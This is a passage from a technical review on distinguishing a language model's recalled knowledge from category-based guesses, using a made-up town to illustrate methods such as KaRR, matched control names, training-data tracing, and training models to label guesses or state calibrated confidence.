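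The difference also does not measure knowledge of the entity alone, because a probability that comes from Llama's own category prior is also information about Llama. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word, then used the probabilities of its most likely first words to predict its errors. In the new subject areas, this method scored 0.731, slightly better than the probe. A strong category prior would make those probabilities high too.

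### The same 80% on different evidence

A probability also does not show what evidence it is based on. Suppose two models both give an 80% chance that Tornavik has no station. One gives 80% because 80 of 100 similar towns have none. The other has a starting estimate of 50%, based on an assumption that half of such towns have a station, and a faint memory of a council page saying Tornavik has none raises it to 80%.

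The two models should respond differently to some new information. If a better survey shows that half of all such towns have a station, the model with the base rate should drop to 50%, while the model with the memory should stay at 80% because it had already assumed that half of them do. If the council page turns out to be unreliable, the model with the memory should return to 50% and the model with the base rate should stay at 80%.

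Other information should change both probabilities equally. If a new timetable is 20 times as likely to list Tornavik when the town has a station as when it has none, finding the town in it should lower both probabilities that it has no station from 80% to about 17%. For a single yes-or-no fact, the starting probability and the strength of the new evidence determine the new probability, if the new evidence is independent of the old. So not every new fact will distinguish the guess from the memory.

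When a belief concerns a rate, the amount of evidence behind it matters too. Someone who starts with no view about a coin and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50%. One more head raises the probability to 60% in the small sample but only to about 51% in the large one.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's *content*, which is its current prediction, from its *weight*, which is the number of new observations it is worth. To test whether language models make this distinction, they gave models either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the counts, then added 16 new tosses. They measured how strongly the final estimate depended on the old tosses (*a*) and on the new ones (*S*). The weight is 16 × *a*/*S*, so if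 the estimate depends four times as strongly on the old tosses as on the new ones, the weight is 64. An ideal reasoner would give both the record and the summary a weight of 64.

Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the record was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary 9 to 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a more direct test of six of the models, the researchers chose records and summaries that led to nearly the same estimate. After the same 16 new tosses, five of the six changed their estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as much in one case as in the other.

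Li and colleagues suggest that models don't store a count of the evidence behind an answer but recompute it each time from the text in their context. When three of the models wrote out the counts in their reasoning first, they gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a record or a summary. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

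All of this evidence was in the prompt, where a model could reread it. A model can't reread its training text, so the results may not apply to a guess about Tornavik. Li and colleagues propose a closer test, in which researchers would train one model on examples and another directly on the resulting probability, then check whether contrary evidence changes both models' estimates equally.

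## How can one test whether an answer depends on the entity?

An experiment can show where a model's answer came from, which a confidence score cannot. If an answer about the town of Tornavik rests on something the model learned about Tornavik, replacing the name with another town's should change the answer or at least its probability. Some tests replace or remove the name. Others examine which entities the model gets wrong, or search its training text.

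### Taking the entity out of the question

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, developed a score called KaRR, for Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio. It needs a fact in three parts, a subject *s*, a relation *r* and an answer *o*, and access to the model's probabilities. It compares the answer's probability after the full question with its probability when the subject or the relation is missing:

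KaRR = √( [P(*o* | *s*, *r*) / P(*o* | *r*)] × [P(*o* | *s*, *r*) / P(*o* | *s*)] )

KaRR's first ratio measures how much the subject raises the probability of the answer, compared with the average over many other subjects. The second ratio does the same for the relation. Cao and colleagues had already compared BERT's answers with and without the subject, but KaRR also averages over different names, such as "Swan of Avon" for Shakespeare, and different wordings. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its KaRR is above 22.

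The table applies the formula to four answers about Tornavik, with made-up probabilities.

| Answer | Full question | Other towns | No relation | Subject ratio | Relation ratio | KaRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor is called Lindqvist (recalled) | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| It is in Sweden (guessed from the name) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| It has no station (recalled) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 99 | 11 |
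| It has no station (guessed) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1 | 80 | 9 |

KaRR correctly classifies the answer about the mayor and the guess about the station. But it wrongly counts "Sweden" as known, because few of the other towns have a Swedish name. It also wrongly rejects the recalled answer about the station. When other towns get "no" with a probability of 0.80, the subject ratio can't exceed 1/0.80 = 1.25, even if the model gives "no" a probability of 1 for Tornavik.

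Comparing odds would help with the station. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, and 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, so the recalled answer has about 25 times the odds of the guess. But odds can also shift by chance, since Zucchet and colleagues found that models become overconfident about people who weren't in their training data.

To validate KaRR, Dong and colleagues had three people write 4,140 prompts about 410 facts for GPT2-XL, and three others rate the model's answers. Kendall's τ between KaRR and the ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for LAMA's method of checking the top answer. A τ of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and a τ of about 0 means they are unrelated. KaRR also marked as unknown 95.18% of the facts that the raters judged the model not to know reliably. However, KaRR counted only about 12% of facts as known to GPT2-XL in the main test, so marking the same share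 as unknown at random would catch about 88%.

The raters judged whether answers were right across different prompts, so a correct guess repeated every time would count as knowledge. Another check came closer to testing for guesses by replacing true answers with false ones that GPT2-XL favours when it is given no subject. KaRR counted 1.94% of these false facts as known and about 17% of the true ones, while LAMA's method counted 3.81% of each. This is good evidence that KaRR rarely counts guesses based on a question's wording as knowledge, but the check doesn't cover guesses based on a name.

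Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, remove one word at a time to find any that the model ignores. If *x* is the full question and *x′* the question without the word, the model has ignored the word when P(*y* | *x*) ≈ P(*y* | *x′*) for the likely answers *y*. The basic comparison is

log [P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y* | *x′*)]

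which is zero when the word makes no difference. With the probabilities above, removing "Tornavik" gives 0 for the guessed "no" and log(0.99/0.80) = 0.21 for the recalled "no". If the model had instead recalled that Tornavik has a station and gave "yes" a probability of 0.95, the result would be log(0.95/0.20) = 1.56. Recall is therefore much easier to detect when the answer is atypical.

The full detection score adds a term for answers that are likely only after the complete question, and predicts an error when the total passes a threshold. In both this paper and the group's later one, the printed formula conflicts with the explanation of what its sign means, so the example uses only the ratio that both scores are based on.

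The reported validation results are mixed. The detector's F-score ranged from 42.1% to 84.3%, depending on the task and model. On questions about celebrities it was 64.1–73.8%, but the models got more than 80% of those questions wrong. If the detector's test set had the same error rate, predicting an error every time would have given an F-score of about 90%. With a revised score, Zhang and colleagues later predicted errors with an accuracy of 18.1–53.3%. Asking the models whether they were confident was far less accurate, at 0–5.3%.

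They also used the comparison to correct answers, by subtracting each answer's log probability without the ignored word from its log probability with it. This raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on questions about when events happened from 41.4% to 65.0%, so the model had evidently learned some of the rarer facts it failed to give. The subtraction would leave only noise for a town the model has learned nothing about.

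### Comparing typical and atypical members

This test needs only a model's answers and a reliable list of the true values. Suppose a model knows the value for a share *k* of the entities and gives the typical value for all the others. If a share *t* of the entities are typical, it gets the known ones right plus a share *t* of the rest:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*t*

Solving for *k* gives *k* = (accuracy − *t*)/(1 − *t*). If 80% of towns have no station (*t* = 0.8) and the model is right about 86% of towns, then *k* = 0.06/0.20 = 0.3, so the model may know only 30% of the facts.

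Of 100 towns, the model gets all 80 typical ones right, whether it knows them or guesses. It gets only the 6 it knows right among the 20 atypical ones, so its accuracy on atypical towns is 30%, which equals *k*. *MoRFI* (2026) sorts questions by how often a model's repeated answers are right. This doesn't separate knowledge from guessing, because a model that always answers "no" would be right every time on all 80 typical towns.

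The formula assumes that knowledge is unrelated to typicality, which may often be false. For example, people write more about a station than about the lack of one. Suppose the model knows half of the 20 atypical towns but only a quarter of the 80 typical ones, so *k* is still 0.3 overall. It then gets 90 towns right, and the formula gives a *k* of 0.5.

It also assumes that a model without the fact always gives the typical value. For yes-or-no questions, that assumption is avoidable. If the model guesses the typical value with probability *g*, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g* on typical members and *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*) on atypical ones. Adding the two gives 1 + *k*, so

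*k* = accuracy on typical members + accuracy on atypical members − 1

whatever *g* is. With *k* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.8, the two accuracies are 0.86 and 0.44, which correctly gives 0.30. The first formula would give −0.12, because overall accuracy would be only 77.6%.

Small samples also make the results imprecise. If a model answers correctly for six of 20 atypical towns, its true accuracy on such towns could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Researchers would need about 320 atypical towns to narrow this to five percentage points either way, so they should seek out atypical towns rather than draw towns at random.

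The estimate also depends on which category the model uses. If a model has learned that mainland towns usually have a station and island towns don't, it can guess some of the "atypical" towns correctly, and the formula counts those guesses as knowledge. And because *k* describes a set of towns, it can't show which of the model's answers about typical towns were guesses.

### Matched control names

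In KaRR's comparison, the answer "Sweden" counted as knowledge because the other towns didn't sound Swedish. A fairer comparison would use names that carry the same cues but that the model has learned nothing about. The most thorough use of such names comes from a different problem, *annotation*, in which a model labels texts for researchers or companies.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested whether models label what a text says about a person or what they already know about someone of that name. They chose 995 people with heavily viewed English Wikipedia articles, mostly from film and television, sport, music and politics. Each got up to four control names:

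- the same first name with another surname
- the same surname with another first name
- the full name with one small spelling change
- an unrelated name matched for region and gender

They excluded control names that belong to notable people. They then put the famous name and its controls into identical short texts and asked for the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. "Cannot determine" was always an option.

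Some texts contradicted the famous person's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others contained only irrelevant details, such as the person having joined a community choir. Any difference between the famous name and its controls must therefore come from the name. Wang and Song ran 121,594 prompts on each of three commercial models in October 2026: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

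The models recognised 93–99% of the famous names. When the text contradicted their prior knowledge, they never gave the remembered label. When the text was silent, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country, but GPT-5.6 Luna often did not. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment when told only that she likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden.

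The table shows how much more often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered label for famous names than for unrelated control names, in percentage points. The last three columns show results with one sentence added to the instructions.

| Label | Standard | "Work fast" | Threat of removal for low accuracy | Bonus for specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
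| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

The model never gave these labels for unrelated names or for names that shared only the first name or surname, and it gave them about 1% of the time for misspelt names. The threat included a request for accuracy but made the labels less valid, presumably because the model interpreted accuracy as truth about the famous person. Even with these incentives, the rate of remembered labels was at most 0.1% when the text contradicted them. Claude and Gemini also stayed at or below 0.1 points when the text didn't indicate the label.

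Under the standard instructions, 354 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 359 unsupported labels were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have found almost no errors. The effect on occupation labels was 30.7 points for people with steady public attention, 7.3 points for those who had drawn attention in a single month, and zero for people the model did not recognise, though there were only 14 of them.

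Knowledge of a name also affected judgements. When job applicants' profiles were sparse, a famous name raised their leadership rating on a ten-point scale by 0.22 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 with Gemini. Wang and Song had set aside 695 of the 995 people to confirm their findings. The Gemini result held up in this group, but the GPT result was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Saying that an applicant had once met a celebrity at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating by 0.19 points when the profile was sparse and lowered it by 0.25 when it was detailed.

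Two safeguards removed all the unsupported occupation, age and country labels: adding a sentence warning that the person might merely share a name with a public figure, and replacing the name with a placeholder. On texts that indicated gender through pronouns, the warning lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%. The placeholder raised it from 85.9% to 100%, but it can't be used when the task requires knowing who the person is. Labelling each text both with and without the name, and keeping the label given without the name when the two differed, raised the model's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9% but doubled the number of requests.

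### From famous names to obscure towns

This audit measures the reverse of a category-based guess, because knowledge of an entity influences a label that should be based on the text. The gender labels are closer to category-based guesses. When the text gave no clue to gender, all three models sometimes inferred it from the first name, for ordinary names as well as famous ones. Wang and Song therefore left gender out of their main measure.

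The same design works here because it keeps the cue constant while changing what the model has learned about the name. To test an answer about Tornavik, researchers would ask the same question about invented towns such as Sarnavik and Tornahamn. They would first search for the invented names, as Jung and Gonen did for PhantomBench, to check that they don't belong to real towns. The score is the probability of the answer for Tornavik minus its average probability for the invented towns. If the model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.90 for every town, including Tornavik, the score is zero and the answer depends only on the cue. If a company doesn't release the probabilities, researchers can ask each question repeatedly and count the answers.

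A score near zero does not prove that the model guessed. The model may recall that Tornavik has no station and guess that Sarnavik has none either, so the two answers match. A misspelt control such as "Tornavig" has a different flaw, because the model might assume that the user meant Tornavik and recall the right fact. When Wang and Song asked models about slightly misspelt names of famous people, the models connected 66–95% of the names with the real person.

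Control names may also carry associations. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to know a real person behind 14–20% of the unrelated control names, so using several controls for each entity is safer than using one. Blocking attention to the name inside the model avoids the need for controls, but it removes the name's category cue along with the identity.

### Searching the training text

If a model's training text says nothing about Tornavik's trains, the model can't be recalling a fact about them when it confidently answers "no". Researchers can check this for open models whose training text is public. *NanoKnow* (2026), for example, sorts questions by whether the answer appears in the text used to train a family of small models called nanochat. Researchers score an answer by whether a passage in the training text supports it, and the difficult part is finding that passage.

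Exact wording is the easiest thing to search for. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches spans of a model's output word for word against trillions of training tokens. Such matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code and found that renaming variables broke longer passages into short matches shared by many documents. Similarly, a search for "Tornavik has no railway station" would miss a council page that says the nearest trains stop 30 kilometres inland.

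*LMEnt* searches by entity instead. It uses hyperlinks, entity linking and similar software to mark which entity each phrase in English Wikipedia refers to, including phrases like "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. This search found more correct passages than text matching for 66–80% of the entities tested. Even far down the list, more than 97% of its results were about the right entity, while the share dropped to 27% for one text search that included alternative names.

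Finding a statement in the training data does not show that the model learned it. *LMEnt*'s own models answered only 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly, although they had trained on all of English Wikipedia. Their accuracy was 66% when the subject and answer often appeared together. The number of passages that mention both predicted accuracy better than the number that mention the subject alone, so a search should look for the particular fact and not just the town.

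*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) uses retrieved training documents to decide whether a model should answer a question. The output probabilities of Pythia, the model studied, overlapped heavily for answerable and unanswerable questions. Retrieving even just the most similar document worked better than all the alternatives tested.

A different approach asks which training passages made an answer more likely. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) named this task *fact tracing*. The largest study of it, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, covers a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training text. Their method, TrackStar, works in three steps:

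1. For each passage, it computes the *gradient*, the direction in which training on that passage would push the model's parameters.
2. It computes the gradient for the answer in question.
3. It ranks the passages by how closely the two directions agree, after corrections that stop long or repetitive passages from dominating.

To check TrackStar's ranking, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a top-ranked passage. This raised the answer's probability by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for passages found by BM25, a keyword search. But BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. Its top ten results included such a passage for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. *DATE-LM* (2025) also reports that BM25 finds supporting examples far more reliably than gradient methods.

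This mismatch helps detect guesses. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage ranked most influential was about a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu, so the answer looks like a guess based on his first name. For Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, whose native language was Dutch, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, so the answer about his language looks like a mixture of recall and guessing.

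Partial matches of this kind were more common for rarer facts, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the model relies instead on associations such as those between names and nationalities. They also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of these, at least one influential passage supported the answer, often because the answer was right in another sense. For example, there is a Victoria Park in Britain as well as in Australia. Most of the influential passages only partly matched the question.

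Influence rankings are noisy, though. The top-ranked passage for where Cadillac was founded was about a podcast on comics. Facts learned early in training may also be harder to trace, because the method uses the finished model's gradients. So the lack of a supporting passage in the top ten does not establish that the model guessed.

Later training complicates the search further. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) searches text from both pretraining and later training to trace a model's stated confidence. Even searching both may not be enough, because models can memorise their own false answers during later training, according to *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026). A model could therefore memorise its own guess about Tornavik, although no document ever stated it.

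### A test of labelling

These methods could be combined to test whether a model labels its guesses. The combination below is original to this reference and untested. It needs an open model with searchable training text, a few hundred real towns with verified facts, and invented names as controls.

1. For each town, choose one attribute whose value the training text states and another that it does not mention. A model then can't pass by labelling every answer about an unfamiliar town.
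2. Compare the model's probabilities for the town with those for the control names. Count a fact as *learned* if the training text states it and the model favours it clearly more for this town. Count it as *not learned* if no passage states or implies it and the probabilities match the controls. Leave out unclear cases.
3. Include typical and atypical values in both groups. If every learned answer were "yes" and every guess "no", a model could pass by labelling each "no".
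4. Ask the questions in ordinary wording, and sort the replies into plain answers, labelled guesses and abstentions.

Let *G* be the share of answers about facts not learned that the model labels as guesses, and *R* the share of answers about learned facts that it gives without such a label. The score is

labelling score = *G* + *R* − 1

A perfect model scores 1. The table shows why the score needs both shares.

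| Model's behaviour | *G* | *R* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Labels everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels half its answers at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Labels 75% of guesses and 10% of recalled facts | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

This score does not measure whether answers are true. An unlabelled guess counts against the model even when it is right, and a labelled guess counts in its favour even when it is wrong because the town is atypical. Researchers should report accuracy separately, along with how often the model abstains and whether its labelled guesses give the typical value.

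Evaluators should also repeat the test with attributes whose typical value holds for 60%, 80% and 95% of towns. A model that labels an answer whenever its confidence is below 90% would label guesses at 60% and 80% but almost none at 95%. If *G* falls as the prior gets stronger, the model is probably reporting its uncertainty rather than what its answer is based on.

Sorting the facts is the weakest part of the test. When a model recalls a fact that is typical of the category, its answer differs little from its answers for control names, so step 2 will discard many of the cases that matter most. The remaining cases will be clearer than average and may make the model look better than it is. Some answers fit neither group because they combine recall with guessing, as when a model recalls that a place is on an island and infers that it has no station. A separate category for these answers would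 need a rule for how much of its reasoning the model should disclose.

Researchers could check the sorting with invented facts. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* trains a model on such facts until it has memorised them. For the labelling test, researchers could write texts about invented towns that state some attributes and omit others, so they would know which facts the model had seen. Those towns would be less realistic, and facts added at the end of training may behave differently from facts learned during pretraining.

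For commercial models, outsiders can't search the training text and often can't see the probabilities. They could still measure *G* on invented towns, where there is nothing to recall, and *R* on well-documented facts that the model gets right even when the value is atypical. But a model could then score well just by distinguishing famous names from unfamiliar ones, which step 1 is meant to prevent.

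## Can models be trained to label their guesses?

A model that has learned nothing about Tornavik's trains can honestly abstain, give the typical answer with a confidence level, or give the typical answer labelled as a guess. The table compares these three responses for a traveller who asks about the station.

| Response | What the traveller gains | What the traveller loses |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know whether Tornavik has a station." | A clear reason to look it up | The useful fact that most such towns have none |
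| "No. I'm 80% sure." | The odds | Any way to tell whether the 80% comes from Tornavik or from towns like it |
| "Most small coastal towns in Sweden have no station, but I don't know about this one." | The typical answer and the reason it could be wrong | Time, because the reply is longer, and an exact figure for the odds |

Travellers can combine a labelled guess with what they already know. Someone who knows that Tornavik has a large ferry port can see that it may not be a typical coastal town. If the model had only replied "80% sure", they could not tell whether that figure already accounted for the port.

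Abstention sacrifices the most right answers when a model is bad at telling them from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues say models usually score 0.70 to 0.85 on this ability, where 0.5 is chance. In their simulation, even a model at 0.85 would have to withhold about 28% of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%.

Labels have drawbacks too. They are unnecessary for obvious assumptions, such as that a town has roads. A guess about someone's native language based on their surname may be unwelcome however carefully the model words it.

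### Languages that mark assumptions

Some languages require speakers to show how they know what they are saying, using markers that linguists call *evidentials*. Aikhenvald's *Tenets of the 'unseen'* describes the five evidentials of Tariana, an Arawak language of north-west Amazonia.

| Evidential | How the speaker knows |
|---|---|
| Visual | They see the uncle frying chicken. |
| Non-visual | They smell the chicken but can't see it. |
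| Inferred | They see grease on the uncle's hands, and he smells of fried chicken. |
| Reported | Someone told them. |
| Assumed | The uncle has enough money for chicken and looks as if he has had a nice meal. |

The assumed form marks statements based on general knowledge or common sense, so it is the closest match for a category-based guess. The match is not exact, because the speaker in the example also knows something about this particular uncle. The same form would presumably cover a guess that starts from a learned fact, such as that Tornavik is on an island.

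Speakers with several sources for a claim normally use the evidential marker for the strongest one, and "assumed" ranks last, below hearsay. Aikhenvald reports that a speaker who misuses evidentials may face accusations of incompetence, or even of sorcery.

English has no such rule. "That must be my mother" can mark an assumption based on when she usually comes home, but "That's my mother" is just as grammatical. A model trained mostly on English is therefore trained on many unmarked assumptions.

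Training on a language with evidentials may not be enough either. Turkish has one past-tense ending for events the speaker presents as directly known and another for hearsay and inference. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026), people's choice of ending depended on how trustworthy the quoted source was. For language models, the effect was unstable and often reversed, according to the summary in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). The benchmark varied how trustworthy a report was, so it doesn't show how models would mark an assumption.

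### What a model falls back on

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it gives whatever kind of response was paired with the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

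Their explanation is that a model can use what it already knows to predict the answer to a familiar training question. For an unfamiliar one it can't, but it can still reduce its training error by learning which responses usually go with such questions. The best it can do is a single "blind guess" for all of them:

P_unf(*y*) = arg min over P(*y*) of Σ L(P(*y*), *s*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, where *s*ᵢ is the target response for example *i* and L is the training loss, which measures how badly the guess fits that target. The question does not appear in the sum, so the blind guess is the same whatever someone asks. In ordinary fine-tuning, that guess is the distribution of target responses among the unfamiliar examples. Zucchet and colleagues' model did much the same during its plateau, when it predicted the overall distribution of birthplaces for everyone.

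Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the model did on it before fine-tuning.

Their first experiment used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects, and trained one model on each of two sets. In the first set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the right answer to an unfamiliar question was always B or C, equally often. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% each for B and C. The two training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference.

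The second experiment used TriviaQA, which asks for short answers, and three versions of the training data:

1. Every question had its true answer.
2. Familiar questions had their true answers, and unfamiliar ones had "I don't know".
3. The same number of questions had "I don't know", but the researchers chose them at random.

On unfamiliar test questions, the first model mostly gave wrong answers and the second increasingly replied "I don't know". The third said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So the number of refusals in the training data matters less than which questions they are attached to.

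Kang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. Guessing at random among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As expected, the model trained on the first version guessed on unfamiliar questions, and the model trained on the second abstained.

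The second setting would not stop a model from making a good category-based guess, because guessing beats abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 60%. The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks would not stop such guesses either.

In longer texts, a model can fall back on a less detailed reply. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an ordinary fine-tuned model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. This looks like a guess from the title, which sounds like a children's story. After reinforcement learning with a reward model built to give low scores to unfamiliar claims, the model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets, though "short films" was still wrong. On average, the share of true facts rose from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries.

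If models answer unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to answer unfamiliar examples, developers could use labelled guesses as the training answers for those examples. Kang and colleagues tested wrong answers, "I don't know" and less detailed replies as training answers, but not labelled guesses, and nobody else seems to have tested those either.

Training a model to label its guesses may be harder than training it to say "I don't know". A blind guess is the same for every question, but a labelled guess about a town has to differ from one about a drill. The model would have to learn a fixed opening, such as "I don't know about this one, but most...", and complete it with what it knows about the category. Kang and colleagues leave open what happens when a question is only partly familiar, as is usual for a category-based guess.

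The training examples also need to label every guess, including the correct ones. If developers label only the answers that the model gets wrong, its lucky guesses stay unlabeled, and the model can't tell them apart from its wrong guesses.

### Marking one claim at a time

A biography usually mixes facts the model has learned with details it has made up, so one "I don't know" for the whole text would be too blunt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to admit ignorance about single claims. They made the training examples in three steps:

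1. The model writes a text about, say, a person. GPT-4o splits it into claims that each contain one piece of information and checks them against retrieved passages.
2. GPT-4o rewrites some of the false claims as admissions of ignorance. "She was born on August 15, 1974" might become "I am not sure when she was born."
3. GPT-4o joins the claims into a readable text again.

They also made a bad version of each text that added doubts about the true claims and left the false ones unchanged. They fine-tuned the model on the good versions, then used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. They ranked the good version above the original and the original above the bad version.

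LoGU has two main measures. *Factual accuracy* is the share of plainly stated claims that are true. *Uncertain accuracy* is the share of admissions of ignorance that are justified. An admission is justified if it concerns a specific detail that the model gets wrong when asked about it directly.

Training raised Mistral 7B's factual accuracy on biographies from 38.8% to 65.4%, and Llama 3 8B's from 51.9% to 71.4%. It also raised Mistral's factual accuracy from 71.3% to 84.3% on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that the researchers had kept out of training.

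Much of the gain came from leaving claims out. Mistral's average biography went from 27.9 false claims to 6.5, and from 17.7 true claims to 12.3. The new biographies averaged only 6.3 admissions of ignorance. Even if each admission replaced a false claim, about 15 false claims per biography disappeared with no admission in their place.

The admissions were also often unnecessary. Mistral's uncertain accuracy was 80.7% on biographies but 54.6% on LongFact, which covers a wider range of topics. For Llama, the figures were 70.9% and 47.5%. Training did make the admissions more specific. Models that were only told to express uncertainty tended to write that they had no detailed information about someone's early life, while trained models more often said they didn't know a particular date.

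The right amount of hedging also depends on the reader. People found the texts most helpful when the researchers set the target share of uncertain claims at 20%. At 60%, the texts were noticeably less helpful and less fluent.

LoGU teaches models a kind of abstention on individual claims. For example, the trained model writes that it is unsure where someone was born, but doesn't add that the name suggests Sweden. LoGU rewrites only false claims, so a guess that happens to be true stays in the training text as a plain statement.

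### How often do models mark what they don't know?

The same group built a benchmark, *UNCLE*, to measure this (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its questions are about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases from Wikidata. Each long question lists the details the reply should cover, such as the director, running time and language of *The Godfather*. Each matching short question covers one of those details.

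To find out what a model knows, they put each short question to it five times. If all five answers were wrong, the detail counted as unknown. They used LoGU's two measures, with unknown details as the standard for a justified admission, and added three more:

- the share of known details that the model gives correctly
- the share of unknown details that it marks as uncertain
- *expression accuracy*, the share of all details that it handles properly, either by getting a known one right or by marking an unknown one

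Ten models from 2023 and 2024 were tested with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. None marked even 10% of its unknown details as uncertain. The table gives percentages for two of the strongest models and for Llama 3 8B before and after attempts to improve it.

| Model | Unknown details marked, long replies | Known details right, long replies | Unknown details marked, short replies | Known details right, short replies |
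|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.0 | 87.2 | 3.1 | 95.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 96.1 | 2.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.1 | 81.6 | 2.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama, with paired examples in the prompt | 11.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 13.9 |
| Llama, trained on short replies | 13.4 | 73.7 | 38.6 | 79.5 |
| Llama, trained on long replies | 40.7 | 57.6 | 71.3 | 61.0 |

Current models probably do better than GPT-4 did, since even GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions. But newer models could share the problems found in the attempts to improve Llama.

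The paired examples showed Llama a confident and a hedged reply to the same question. On short questions, it then hedged almost everything, including most of what it knew. Training led to less hedging than this but still made the model doubt known facts, much as Cheang and colleagues' refusal training had. After training on long texts, Llama marked far more unknown details in long replies. But it also got so many fewer known details right that its expression accuracy barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%. On short questions, expression accuracy rose from 55.8% to 65.0%.

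Training on short replies also carried over poorly to long ones, where Llama still marked only 13.4% of its unknown details. Training on long replies carried over much better to short ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on replies with several uncertain details can easily handle a reply with just one.

UNCLE is poorly suited to measuring category-based guesses because it counts a detail as known if at least one of five answers is right. Suppose 80 of 100 towns have no station, and a model that has learned nothing about any of them answers "no station" with a probability of 80%. At least one of its five answers will be right for practically all of the 80 towns without a station and for about 67% of the 20 with one. UNCLE would therefore count about 93 of the 100 as known, and a model that labelled its guesses about those towns would lose points. Some of UNCLE's real questions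 have the same weakness, since a film's language is often easy to guess from its title.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also learn to put a number on its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model states, the reward is

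R = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

They prove that the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p* and the model states *q* = *p*, the average reward is *p*². A model that correctly states an 80% chance gets 0.64 on average, and one that correctly states a 50% chance gets 0.25.

Some penalties, such as a logarithmic one, can favor obviously wrong answers over honest guesses. A guess with a 50% chance of being right, labeled with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. An obviously wrong answer labeled with zero confidence would score higher, at exactly 0.

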